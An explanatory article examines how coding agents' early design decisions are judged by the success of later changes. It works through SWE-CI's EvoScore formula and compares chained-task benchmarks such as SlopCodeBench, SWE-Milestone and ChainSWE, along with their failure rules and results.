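# Judging an agent's earlier design decisions by how well later changes go

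## What a score on future changes is meant to measure

AI coding agents are programs that use a language model to read a program's source code (its codebase), edit its files and run commands. Developers first gave them one small job at a time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *FeatureArc* that developers have more recently begun to hand over a whole feature, from its first version through several extensions, without checking the work in between. The agent's early decisions, such as how to divide the program into parts or where to keep its data, then constrain whoever extends the program later.

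A future-modification score grades an agent's early design decisions indirectly. The evaluator asks for further changes to what the agent built, measures how well they succeed, and treats success as a sign that the earlier work was good. One such score, EvoScore, comes from *SWE-CI* (2026) by Chen, Xu and colleagues, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) made from the histories of real Python projects. The motive is largely economic. *SWE-CI* repeats an old estimate that maintenance accounts for 60 to 80 percent of software's lifetime cost, so a grade that covers only the first version leaves out most of that cost.

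### Two programs that pass the same tests

Most benchmarks for coding agents use snapshot evaluation, in which the agent gets one task on prepared code and the evaluator grades the result once, with tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs the software on a known input and compares the output with the right answer. Hidden tests, which the agent cannot see, usually determine success.

SWE-bench, a widely used snapshot benchmark, takes its tasks from problems reported in twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two sets of tests that come with each task. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once a correct fix is in place, so they check that the agent did what the task required. The pass-to-pass tests already pass before the fix and must still pass after it. They are meant to catch regressions, which are tests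 that passed before a change and fail after it. An agent solves the task only if both sets pass.

*StatePortal* (2026), a paper on testing interactive software, points out that a test is fail-to-pass or pass-to-pass only relative to two particular versions of the code. A test's label can therefore change from one task to the next in a chain, meaning a sequence of tasks on one codebase in which each task starts from the code the previous one left. A test that had to start passing at the first task has to keep passing at the second, and usually at every later task. As a result, the number of old tests grows, and an agent can fail a late task by breaking something it got right much earlier.

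Both kinds of test check only behaviour, so two programs that give the right output on every test input get the same grade, however different their code is. Chen and colleagues describe one agent that hard-codes a brittle fix and another that writes clean, extensible code. Both may pass the same tests, in which case a snapshot evaluation can't distinguish them.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026), by Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, is a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. One of its tasks illustrates the difference. The agent builds a code search tool in five steps and learns of each step only when it gets there. At the first step, the tool needs to search only Python files, for either exact text or a regular expression (a compact notation for text patterns). The second step adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches by code structure, with placeholders that can stand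 for any single element of the code. The fourth adds automatic fixes and finer ways of selecting code, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

Two solutions to the first step can both pass every test but differ in how much work later changes take. In one, the search function looks for file names ending in ".py" and prints "python" beside every match, since no other answer is possible at this point. The other has a table of languages with their file endings, a separate component for reading each language, and a search function with nothing specific to Python. This second program is longer, and the extra code brings no benefit at step one. When JavaScript and C++ have to be supported, extending it means adding rows to the table and a component for each new language. Extending the first program means finding and rewriting every line that holds only for Python, and Orlanski and colleagues expect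 an agent that started this way to face such rewrites at step two and again at step five. The choice of search method can cause a similar problem. A tool built entirely around regular expressions works well until someone wants to search by structure, and then the whole architecture has to be replaced.

Orlanski and colleagues use this example to illustrate their benchmark. They do not report giving both programs to the same agent, so it should not be read as a finding. Their early runs only partly fit the example. In the post announcing a first version of the benchmark, the SlopCodeBench team wrote that almost every agent passed the first two steps of code search, but none passed the third step, which introduced searches by structure, or any step after it. So any hard-coding those agents did at step one did not stop them from adding two languages. They failed where the task itself becomes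 much harder, and the cause could be a poor start or just the difficulty of the step.

Broader evidence indicates that success at the first stage is a poor guide to the rest. Wang and colleagues ran 10 agents on 73 features, each of which grows over 2 to 10 stages, and each agent built on its own earlier code. Overall, the agents passed 62.7 percent of first stages, but only 28.5 percent of features fully worked at the end. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, passed 83.6 percent of first stages and completed 49.3 percent of features. These drops don't prove that early decisions did any damage. If three stages each succeed 62.7 percent of the time, independently of one another, all three succeed in only about 25 percent of cases.

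### What stands for what

A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of another because it is easier to get and they expect the two to be correlated. A future-modification score is a proxy, and Chen and colleagues call EvoScore one. In the code-search example, the design decision is the choice at step one between a fixed check for Python and a table of languages. The later success is what the evaluator observes, such as the share of hidden tests that pass after an agent has added JavaScript and C++. The target outcome is what somebody cares about, such as the cost to a company of maintaining the search tool over five years. Nobody who runs a benchmark can wait five years, so evaluators measure the later success instead.

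That one observation is used to support two inferences. The first is that the earlier decision caused the later success. The second is that success on a few test tasks predicts how much work the program will take to maintain over the years. Either can fail while the other holds. If a very capable agent gets the hard-coded program, rewrites it in ten minutes and passes everything, the first inference fails, because the decision was poor despite the good result. Suppose instead that the table of languages did cause the later success, but the company that owns the tool never needs another language and spends its five years making searches faster. Then the first inference is sound, but the second fails. Chen and colleagues state the idea behind their benchmark as "Maintainability can be revealed by tracking how functional correctness changes over time." This is best read as a hypothesis that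 depends on both inferences.

The observation itself can also be faulty, since hidden tests sometimes reject correct work. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4 percent of them. The rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, because the audit covered only tasks that gave the model trouble. In one case the tests tried to load a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so valid solutions without a function of that name failed. This sort of fault is worse than random error for a future-modification score, because tests that depend on particular internal names favour programs that happen to resemble the original project, and the score then partly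 reflects that resemblance.

### Maintainability and technical debt

This quality is usually called maintainability. The international standard on software quality, ISO/IEC 25010 (2023), defines it as the capability of a product "to be modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". Tests roughly capture effectiveness, since they check whether a change works. A count of passed tests leaves out efficiency, meaning the time and money a change takes, which can vary a good deal independently of test results. Orlanski and colleagues found that the mean cost of a step grew 2.2-fold from the start of a problem to its end, though part of that rise may come from later steps being larger.

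Chen and colleagues define maintainable software more narrowly, as software that people can modify effectively without introducing defects or degrading what is already there. This is close to the definition of modifiability in an older wording of the standard, listed on the web page *Maintainability*, which makes it one of five parts of maintainability. The other four are modularity, reusability, analysability (how easily someone can diagnose a fault or foresee the effects of a change) and testability. Success on later changes may depend on all five, but a score based on that success does not measure each one separately.

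A design's score on future changes can depend on who its intended maintainers are. *Evaluating the Effect of a Delegated versus Centralized Control Style* (Arisholm and Sjøberg, 2004) compared two designs of a Java program that runs a coffee machine. In the centralized design, a single component holds the prices, the ingredients and the steps for making each drink. The delegated design spreads this information over many small components, so that each product holds its own recipe and price. Experts considered the delegated design much better. The experiment randomly assigned 99 professional consultants and 59 students to one design or the other, and each person made four changes, each building on the last. In *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, Arisholm reviewed this and related experiments and concluded that changes to the delegated design took more time on average and produced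 more defects, especially among undergraduates and junior consultants. Only senior consultants seemed to have the skill to benefit from it. The proposed explanation is that novices understand code by tracing it step by step in their heads, which is harder when the logic is scattered.

So it makes little sense to ask which of the two designs is more maintainable without saying for whom. A note to the ISO/IEC definition allows maintainability to mean either something inherent in the product or something the maintainers experience. A future-modification score measures the maintainers' experience and, in most uses, serves as a proxy for the inherent quality.

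Technical debt is the extra work that an expedient change adds to later changes. Cunningham introduced the metaphor in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on building financial software. Cunningham wrote that immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely, but too much of it makes a program impossible to master. Shipping such code is like borrowing. The time developers later lose to it is the interest, and a rewrite pays off the loan. Cunningham's report describes the same problem as the example of the two programs that pass the same tests.

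Cunningham thought a little debt was useful because it speeds development, provided that someone repays it promptly, but people who borrow the metaphor often leave this out. The hard-coded search tool may have been the right thing to write on the first day if a customer needed it that afternoon. It did make later changes harder, but a score computed from those changes alone leaves out the benefit of having the tool sooner.

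### Work other than code

The idea also applies outside software. Some agents keep a skill library, a store of routines that they write once and reuse. A train-booking routine with a fixed departure city works for the trip it was written for but fails when a later trip starts somewhere else. An agent may also keep notes for its own later use, and a note that a certain setting "fixed the problem" helps little if it doesn't say which problem. If an agent planning a study decides to store only averages, nobody can later work out how the effect differed between groups of patients. In each case, one could grade the early work by setting later tasks that draw on it. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents because the later tasks are easy to find and grade. Public software projects record thousands of successive changes, often with tests, and no comparable archive exists for research plans.

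### The central difficulty

Later success depends on the earlier decisions, who does the later work, which tasks arrive, and luck, so a failed change does not by itself reveal which of the four was responsible. In the coffee-machine experiment, the same design helped seniors and hurt novices. The tasks matter because a design prepares for some futures and not for others. Cunningham told Venners in the interview *Working the Program* that people keep designing systems to make tomorrow's work easy, then find they had misunderstood that work and made it harder. A table of languages, for example, is a good decision if new languages are added later, but otherwise it is clutter. Luck also affects the result. When the SlopCodeBench team ran the same agents repeatedly on the same problems, the standard deviation of the share of tests passed rose from about 12 percent of the mean at the first step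 to 31 percent at the last. The team interprets this as small early choices compounding. That may well be right, but a falling mean would also raise the ratio, and an early choice that varies from run to run is itself partly luck.

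## Computing a score: EvoScore worked through

SWE-CI takes its name from continuous integration, the practice of merging small changes into a shared codebase and running its tests automatically after each one. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. In each task, the agent starts with an old version of a project and has up to 20 rounds to make it pass the tests of a newer version. EvoScore combines the test results from all the rounds into one number. Working through the calculation by hand shows that this number depends on several things besides the quality of the agent's design.

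### How a project's history becomes a task

Chen and colleagues searched all the Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers publish code. They kept projects with at least three years of active maintenance, more than 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), a set of tests, files listing the outside libraries the project needs, and a licence that permits reuse. That left 4,923 projects. In each project's history, they looked for the longest stretches during which the list of outside libraries stayed the same. The first version in each stretch can serve as the start of a task and the last as its target. After dropping pairs of versions with fewer than 1,000 changed lines, they had 8,311 candidate tasks.

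For each candidate pair, the team then automatically built a software environment from the target version and ran the target's tests in it. Most pairs failed this step, leaving 1,458. Next, the team ran the target's tests on the starting version. It discarded pairs whose tests would not launch and pairs where the two versions differed by fewer than five passing tests, which left 137. The benchmark consists of the 100 pairs with the longest time spans and the most commits (saved sets of changes).

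On average, 233 days and 71 commits separate the start from the target. Chen and colleagues clarify on the dataset's web page that the 233 days describe the project's past. The agent works for far less time and does not retrace the 71 commits. It only has to produce code that passes the same tests as the target.

Because of this selection, the agent begins with a program that people wrote and maintained for years. Its early decisions are therefore a few rounds of edits to somebody else's design, whereas in SlopCodeBench the agent extends a program that it wrote itself. All agents get the same starting code, so comparisons between them remain fair in this respect, but differences between their designs are less likely to show in a future-modification score. Keeping the libraries constant also rules out adapting a program to new library versions, which is a routine part of real maintenance.

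### What happens in a round

One language model normally plays two roles, the Architect and the Programmer. Before each round, a program outside the agents' control runs the target's tests on the current code and stores the details of every test that does not yet pass. The Architect reads these details, the tests and the source code, works out why the tests fail, and writes a document with one to five requirements. Each requirement gives a place in the code, the current problem, the desired behaviour and a way to check that the change worked. The Architect is supposed to leave the coding choices to the Programmer, who reads the document and edits the code. The tests then run again, and the next round starts from the code as the Programmer left it.

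The Architect's instructions also rank the possible requirements. Changes that would make the most failing tests pass come first. When two changes would fix about the same number of tests, the Architect should put errors that stop tests from loading ahead of ordinary failures, and repairs to shared, low-level modules ahead of fixes for a single test case. So the protocol pushes large gains into the early rounds, whichever model is used.

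Neither role may run tests. A developer who mistypes a function name usually finds out within a minute, but in SWE-CI the mistake stays in the code until the round ends, and fixing it may take another round. The Programmer must also make only the changes the requirements call for and not "over-develop".

Both roles can read all the target tests from the first round on, whereas SlopCodeBench hides later steps. If the code search tool were a SWE-CI task, the tests for Go, Rust and Java would already be in the folder while the agent wrote its first search for Python files. The agent wouldn't need a design that copes with unforeseen requirements, because it could read the future ones in advance. However, visible tests avoid SWE-bench Verified's problem with undisclosed function names, since a SWE-CI Programmer can look a name up.

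### Normalized change

After each round, the evaluator counts how many of the target's tests pass and converts the count into a number between -1 and 1, which Chen and colleagues call the normalized change. Let s be the number of tests that pass on the starting version, t the number that pass on the target version, and n the number that pass now. Then the normalized change a is:

a = (n − s) / (t − s), if n is at least s

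a = (n − s) / s, if n is less than s

Suppose 80 tests pass at the start and 100 at the target. If 90 pass after some round, the agent has closed half the 20-test gap, so a is 10/20 = 0.5. If only 72 pass, the agent has broken more tests than it fixed, and a is −8/80 = −0.1. A value of 1 means the agent has closed the whole gap, and −1 means no tests pass.

Chen and colleagues chose the two denominators so that gains and losses always fall in the same range, whatever the size of the project. As a result, a test doesn't have a constant value. In the example, each test gained above the starting level adds 0.05, while each test lost below that level subtracts only 0.0125. If 88 tests pass after one round and 72 after the next, the normalized changes are 0.4 and −0.1, which average 0.15. The agent therefore gets credit for progress even though an average of 80 tests passed, the same number as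 at the start.

The size of this effect varies from task to task. In a project where 1,000 tests pass at the start and 1,005 at the target, the smallest gap that the selection allows, gaining one test adds 0.2 and losing one below the start subtracts 0.001. The imbalance reverses in a project with 10 passing tests at the start and 110 at the target, where losing a test subtracts ten times as much as gaining one adds. Since EvoScore treats both tasks alike, an agent's average over the benchmark depends partly on which kind of project it damages.

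The normalized change also subtracts losses from gains. In the first example, an agent that fixes ten tests and breaks five gets 0.25, the same as an agent that fixes five and breaks none. A company would probably see a large difference between the two, because the five broken tests may cover features that customers already use. Regressions therefore need a separate count.

### Weighting the rounds

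EvoScore is a weighted average of the normalized changes over all rounds. With k rounds, and with a₁ for the normalized change after the first round, a₂ after the second and so on, the formula is:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᵏaₖ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᵏ)

The number γ (gamma) sets how much each round counts relative to the one before. At gamma 1 all rounds count equally, and at gamma 2 each round counts twice as much as the previous one. Chen and colleagues set gamma at 1 or above, reasoning that a maintainable codebase stays easy to modify over time, so later rounds are better evidence of maintainability.

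The choice of gamma can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents work on the same task for four rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | EvoScore at gamma 1 | EvoScore at gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.525 | 0.467 |
| Agent B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.633 |

At gamma 2 the four weights are 2, 4, 8 and 16, which add up to 30. Agent A scores (1.2 + 2.4 + 4 + 6.4) / 30 = 0.467, and agent B scores (0.2 + 1.2 + 4.8 + 12.8) / 30 = 0.633. Agent A leads when gamma is below about 1.21, and agent B leads above that. The data gives no basis for choosing 1.1 over 1.3, or the reverse, so a published ranking that gives only one gamma may hide a reversal of this kind.

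Over 20 rounds, small differences in gamma have large effects. At gamma 1.1, the last ten rounds carry 72 percent of the weight. At gamma 2, the last round alone carries half the weight and the last three carry 87.5 percent, so EvoScore measures little more than the agent's final results. An evaluator who wants that could report the final test result instead.

Setting gamma above 1 gives later rounds more weight. If the target outcome is a cost or benefit to a company, this reverses the usual practice of counting the near future more heavily than the far future. A feature that works from the first month is useful in every month after that. The weighting makes more sense if the early rounds are meant to create code and the late rounds to test how well that code takes changes. In that case, though, the evaluator should look at how well the late changes went, which EvoScore doesn't quite measure.

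This is because the normalized change compares the current code with the starting version, not with the previous round's code. An agent that reached 0.6 in the first round and then did nothing would score 0.6 at every gamma. It would beat agent A at any gamma of 1 or more, and agent B at gamma 1, without ever successfully changing its own work. The two agents look quite different when each round is compared with the one before. After the first round, A's changes are 0, −0.1 and −0.1, and B's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2.

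### Did agent B design better, or only start slowly?

The differences seem to favor B, and Chen and colleagues have an explanation like the following in mind. Agent B may have spent its first round reorganizing a shared module, which made few tests pass at the time but simplified all the later changes. Agent A may have rushed to pass the first batch of tests by adding special cases, which then got in its way.

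The same numbers could also result from a simple mistake. Suppose B wrote ordinary code in round one but misspelled a module's name. Many tests would fail to load, and B could not run them, so it would not find out until the next round. Once B fixed the name, the tests would pass and its score would rise, even though its design was no better than A's.

B's later rounds were probably easier, too. After round one, A had 40 percent of the gap left to close and B had 90 percent. The Architect first asks for the changes that make the most tests pass, so A's remaining tests were likely the hard ones, while B still had most of the easy ones left. The two agents therefore had different tasks in round three. Hard requirements alone don't explain A's fall from 0.6 to 0.4, because they would leave the score flat. But an agent that keeps working on a hard problem without being able to run the tests may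 well break working code, even if that code is well designed.

Because every weight is positive, a slow start always lowers an agent's EvoScore, whatever the value of gamma. But an agent that starts slowly rises in rank as gamma increases, because its weak early rounds then count for less. This affects how to read the published results, since Chen and colleagues use a model's rise or fall in rank to judge how much its provider cares about maintainability.

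### Runs that finish early

The formula needs a value for k, the number of rounds. The maximum is twenty, but an agent might pass every test in round three, and the paper does not specify how to score such a run. The SWE-CI team has announced that the benchmark will move to *Otter*, a framework for evaluating agents over several turns. Its developer, GalenChen320, describes a loop that stops as soon as the tests pass or the turns run out. If SWE-CI works the same way, its runs differ in length, and the evaluator has to decide how to treat the rounds missing from runs that stop early.

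How the evaluator treats the rounds left after an agent finishes can matter as much as gamma. Suppose agent C scores 0.2 in its first round and finishes with 1.0 in its second, while agent D scores 0.7 for nine rounds and finishes with 1.0 in the tenth. With gamma at 1, averaging over only the rounds each agent used gives C 0.6 and D 0.73, so the agent that took five times as many rounds wins. Filling the remaining rounds, up to 20, with the final score gives C 0.96 and D 0.865. Filling seems the better rule, since finished software stays finished, and under it an agent can't gain by spending extra rounds at a middling score. Anyone comparing a new agent with the published scores would have to look for the actual rule in the released code.

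### Results for 20 models

Chen and colleagues ran 20 models from eight providers, all in the same agent software (iFlow CLI). The experiments used more than 10 billion tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. If each model ran each task once, that is about five million tokens per run, which makes this kind of evaluation fairly expensive.

Within each provider, newer models always had a higher EvoScore than older ones, and the models from 2026 improved by more than their predecessors had. The Claude Opus models led throughout, and GLM-5 also did well. The latest version of the paper dates from April 2026, and coding agents have improved a good deal since. Vals AI's leaderboard for the snapshot benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), had Claude Opus 5 at 97 percent on 1 September and six other models at 95 percent or more. Scores this close barely distinguish the models, which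 is a good argument for longer evaluations of some kind, but they don't show how the newer models would do on SWE-CI.

When Chen and colleagues raised gamma, the MiniMax, DeepSeek and GPT models fell in the rankings, and the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Claude and Doubao kept roughly the same rank because they were so far ahead of or behind the others that the weights made little difference. Chen and colleagues interpret a rise as a preference for long-term maintainability and a fall as a preference for short-term gains, and they conjecture that the providers train their models differently.

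Models from one provider tend to move in the same direction, which supports this reading, because pure noise would not group them by company. The pattern shows that the providers' models differ in when they make their progress, but not why. A family of models would also rise with gamma if it made small, cautious edits, or if it often broke the loading of tests in round one and repaired it in round two. Neither habit amounts to prioritising maintainability. Telling these explanations apart would require reading the code from the early rounds, or at least checking which tests failed in them and why.

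The regression results look more worrying at first. Chen and colleagues define the zero-regression rate as the share of tasks in which a model breaks no passing test in any round. For most of the models it was below 0.25, meaning they broke a passing test in more than three quarters of their tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus models, got above 0.5.

Some of this comes from the way the benchmark works. The agents can't run the tests, so they can't catch a regression before the round ends, whereas a developer with a test suite would catch many of them. As Chen and colleagues point out, a model may also recover from a regression in a later round, and the zero-regression rate doesn't reflect that. The rate also depends on the length of the run. A model with a 10 percent chance of breaking something in each round has a 59 percent chance of getting through five rounds without a regression,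 but only a 12 percent chance of getting through 20. If runs stop once the tests pass, a model that finishes quickly will have a better rate than a slower model with the same chance of a regression in each round.

If technical debt were building up in the agents' code, regressions would probably become more frequent from round to round. Chen and colleagues report that they did for 12 of the 20 models. If each model were equally likely to show a rise or a fall, 12 or more would show a rise about a quarter of the time. The average size of a regression fell over the rounds in 11 of the 20 models, which is closer still to an even split. These counts ignore how strong each model's trend was, so some models may show a real effect, but the counts are weak evidence for a general one.

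To explain the trend, Chen and colleagues conjecture that models settle the easy requirements first and later resort to trial and error on the harder ones, which causes more frequent but smaller breakages. This explanation doesn't involve debt. It is plausible and fits the order in which the Architect has to pick requirements, but it also calls the benchmark's main claim into question. If harder leftover requirements can explain why regressions become more common in late rounds, they can equally explain why progress slows then, and a weak finish is no longer a sign of poor early decisions.

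### Does EvoScore measure maintainability?

Chen and colleagues describe EvoScore as rewarding agents "whose earlier decisions facilitate subsequent evolution". The formula would do so if nothing else varied between agents, but in SWE-CI quite a lot else varies. The protocol also limits how far an agent can make such decisions.

To make a design flexible, an agent has to do more than the current requirement demands. SWE-CI instructs its Programmer to make only necessary changes, so a Programmer that built the code search tool's table of languages while the requirements mentioned only Python would be going against its instructions. Code can still be better or worse within those limits, and the Architect's preference for shared modules over special cases encourages flexible design a little. But the agent that Chen and colleagues want to reward, one that gives up early speed for a cleaner and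 more extensible design, would have to go beyond what the benchmark's instructions allow.

Another problem is that SWE-CI's target is fixed. All the tests exist from the start, and each round's requirements are whatever the agent has not managed yet. In real maintenance, new requests that nobody had written down before arrive whether or not the old work is finished. The "future modifications" in SWE-CI are mostly unfinished parts of one large job. An agent that keeps failing the same test therefore faces it round after round, and each failure lowers its score as though it were a new one.

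Suppose a very strong model writes five broad requirements in the first round, implements them all and passes every test. Its EvoScore is 1, the highest possible, but nobody has changed its code since, so there is no evidence that the code is easy to change. As models improve and need fewer rounds, EvoScore provides less evidence about maintainability and becomes a snapshot evaluation with a large task.

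The ranking of the 20 models gives some reason to think this is already partly happening. It largely follows the solved rate, which is the share of tasks in which a model reaches the target. The formula makes this likely, because a run that ends at 1.0 gets a high score at any large gamma. Maintainability may still play a role, since an agent whose code has become tangled may fail to finish for that reason. But a model that is simply better at programming would also finish more tasks, so we can't tell from the ranking which explanation is right. Even on the tasks they solved, all 20 models did worse than the human developers on a static code measure meant to reflect maintainability.

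Using one model in both roles makes the two explanations even harder to separate. A model that is good at diagnosing failures writes better requirements and then carries them out better as the Programmer. It also copes better with any poor code it wrote earlier. All of this raises its EvoScore without requiring a good early design. To compare Agents A and B properly, somebody would have to give the same worker the code each agent had after round one, with the same changes to make to both versions.

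## Choosing the later tasks and what carries over between them

In SWE-CI, the task in each round is whatever part of one large job the agent hasn't finished. Most other benchmarks with chained tasks use a separate, prepared task for each step. Their designers have to choose where the tasks come from, how much of the program's structure to dictate, and what to do when the agent fails a task. These choices affect whether a poor early design shows in the score.

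### Project histories and hand-written tasks

The history of a public project supplies real changes in a real order, but someone has to divide it into tasks. A single commit may only correct a typo, and a release may combine hundreds of commits, so *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first called EvoClaw, uses tasks of a size in between. A language model grouped related commits into "milestones" and identified the dependencies between them. The 98 milestones come from seven projects in five programming languages, and the agent receives each one only after finishing those it depends on. A model also wrote the task descriptions from the original developers' code, and human reviewers checked that the descriptions were complete and did not give away the solution.

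*CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) links 304 bug fixes from six existing snapshot benchmarks into 100 chains from 54 Python projects, and 97 of the chains have exactly three bugs. It excludes sequences in which the fixes had no files, functions or classes in common. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) instead groups pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) from the same period. Its dataset, SWE-STEPS, has 168 chains with 963 pull requests from six Python projects, but only 48.7 percent of the chains contain pull requests that depend on one another. In the rest, the agent's early work may not affect the later tasks, so success on those tasks is poor evidence about its early decisions.

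All three benchmarks share SWE-CI's limitation that the agent did not design the main structure of the code. About half of the 69 tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) avoid this problem by starting from an empty or nearly empty folder. In one of them, the agent writes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for version 5.1 of the language Lua, then upgrades it version by version to 5.5, so it works from its own design through a real sequence of changes.

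Another drawback of a public history is that the agent may already know it. For example, Lua 5.3 introduced integers as a separate kind of number. A model that remembers this from its training data can prepare for it at the first step, and its design will seem to show more foresight than it does. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out memorization.

Hand-written tasks reduce this risk. Orlanski and colleagues wrote all 36 problems in SlopCodeBench themselves, with 3 to 8 steps each and 196 in total. They threw out drafts that did not test design decisions and drafts that a leading agent could solve in one go. This makes the effects of a bad design easier to detect, but the problems are probably less typical of ordinary work.

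### How much of the design to dictate

Orlanski and colleagues argue that a task should specify only the program's external behavior and that the tests should stay hidden. In the code search problem, the first step specifies the command that a user types (a folder, a file of search rules and an optional text encoding) and the output format. The tests run the program as a user would. If the description also required a function called "load_parser" that takes the name of a language, the agent would know to handle each language separately and would be much less likely to hard-code Python. Visible tests can reveal a design in the same way, because they often call internal functions by name.

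Shastry and colleagues instead give their agents the names and inputs of the functions that the tests expect, so that a correct solution doesn't fail because it used different names. When tests fail, the agent sees the error messages and can try again, up to three rounds per pull request. But the supplied names and inputs are part of the original developers' design, so the chains show less about how well agents design programs themselves.

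Hiding all the tests also causes a problem, because the agent must guess whatever the description leaves open. In the third step of code search, an example shows the order in which several matches should appear, but the description never states the rule. An agent that overlooks the example can fail even if its design is good. Zeng and colleagues reduce the guesswork by taking the description and the tests from the same material where they can, such as the Lua manual and Lua's official test suite. Many steps also come with practice tests, while most of the tests that decide the grade stay hidden. This is probably the best arrangement described here for detecting poor design, but it works only for software with such a detailed specification.

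In a chain of bug fixes, a later test may depend on code that the official fix for an earlier bug added, even though the bug report never mentioned that code. In one ChainSWE chain from the MONAI project, the official fix changed five files. The agent changed only the two that the report named, and a later test failed because the other changes were missing. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their chain failures come from requirements nobody could have inferred. In the results, these failures look the same as failures caused by careless early work.

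### One mistake under three failure rules

Suppose an agent builds an expense tracker in five tasks: (1) record expenses and add them up, (2) support foreign currencies, (3) add monthly reports, (4) import bank statements, and (5) warn users who go over budget. In task 2, the agent rounds each converted amount too early, so totals with many foreign expenses are off by a cent and one hidden test fails. The agent never notices this mistake and makes no others.

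The failure rule determines what happens next. Under the carry-forward rule, task 3 starts from the code with the rounding error. SlopCodeBench, SWE-Milestone and Multi-step SWE use this rule, as do the sequential runs of ChainSWE and SWE-STEPS. Under the stop rule, the chain ends and the remaining tasks count as failures. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. Under the reset rule, the evaluator replaces the agent's code with a reference solution before each new task. Several of these benchmarks include runs with resets for comparison.

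With the carry-forward rule, the evaluator also has to decide which tests count. Orlanski and colleagues report three versions:

- Strict success means that the program passes every test of the current task and of all earlier tasks.
- Isolated success means that it passes every test of the current task, whatever happens to the older tests.
- Core success means that it passes the tests of behaviour that the task description states or shows, which leaves out error handling and less obvious cases.

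In the example, the failed rounding test is an inherited failure from task 3 onward, a test of an earlier task that already fails when the next task begins. The agent can't achieve strict success until it repairs this failure. The tests for tasks 3 and 4 use only domestic expenses, so the agent achieves isolated success on both. It does not on task 5, because one of that task's tests has foreign purchases that go over budget by exactly one cent. The program passes all the core tests, which use simple amounts.

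| Rule and score | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry forward, strict | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | 20% |
| Carry forward, isolated | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | 60% |
| Carry forward, core | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
| Stop | pass | fail | not run | not run | not run | 20% |
| Reset | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | 80% |

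The same rounding error can produce a score from 20 to 100 percent, depending on the rule. Strict carry-forward and the stop rule give the same score here only because the agent never repairs the error. If the agent fixed it during task 4, the strict carry-forward score would rise to 60 percent, while the stop rule would still give 20 percent.

Shen and colleagues chose the stop rule because, they argue, repairing a broken program and keeping a working one intact are different abilities, and letting the agent continue after a failure would mix the two in one score. The rule shows where the program stopped meeting its requirements, but it also makes the score depend heavily on where the mistake occurs, since the same rounding error at task 5 would have given 80 percent. It also discards the tasks after the failure, which are the ones that would show how hard the code is to extend, so weak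 agents drop out before they reach the harder revisions.

A more basic objection to resets is that early decisions can no longer affect later results if a reference solution replaces the agent's code, as Orlanski and colleagues point out. Resets on their own turn a chain into a series of snapshot evaluations. They become useful when the evaluator also runs the same tasks on the agent's own code and compares the results.

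### Strict, isolated and core results on SlopCodeBench

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models on SlopCodeBench, and none completed a single problem from start to finish. GPT 5.5 had the highest strict success rate, at 14.8 percent of the 196 steps. Its core success rate was 66.8 percent. Its isolated success rate was 28.1 percent, meaning that it passed all the new tests at 55 steps, but it failed at least one older test at 26 of those.

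The drop from core to isolated success is much larger and does not involve old tests. GPT 5.5 usually did what the description spelled out but missed errors and unusual cases. Poor design may still contribute because isolated success, despite its name, is measured on work that builds on the agent's own earlier code.

The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, covered 24 combinations of model and agent software in June 2026. GPT 5.5 also ranked first there, with almost the same scores (14.29 percent strict and 28.06 percent isolated).

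### The agent's own code against reference code

Four of the benchmarks have results for both conditions:

| Benchmark | What counts | From reference code | From the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues | Score with partial credit, best models | over 80% | 38.0% |
| ChainSWE, Jin and colleagues | Bugs fixed, average of seven models | 58.9% | 36.5% |
| ChainSWE, Jin and colleagues | Whole chains, average of seven models | 20.0% | 17.0% |
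| SWE-STEPS, Shastry and colleagues | Pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 43.8% |
| EvoCode-Bench, Shen and colleagues | Rounds, Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 54.0% (best of four runs, stop rule) |

SWE-Milestone has the largest drop in scores between separate tasks and tasks done in sequence. Deng and colleagues tested 12 models, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result when working on the agent's own code. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2 percent on separate tasks and 21.1 percent in sequence.

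These figures are not shares of tasks solved. For each milestone, recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests it fixed with the tests it broke:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that fixes 8 of 10 required tests and breaks 2 old ones has a recall of 0.8, a precision of 0.82 and a score of 0.81. If it breaks 200 old tests instead, its score is 0.08. A milestone has on average 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones, so one bad edit to a shared module could easily break hundreds. Some of the fall from 80 to 38 percent therefore reflects how sharply the score drops when a single fault breaks many tests. Gemini 3 Pro had the best result on the stricter measure, passing every test in 13.4 percent of milestones.

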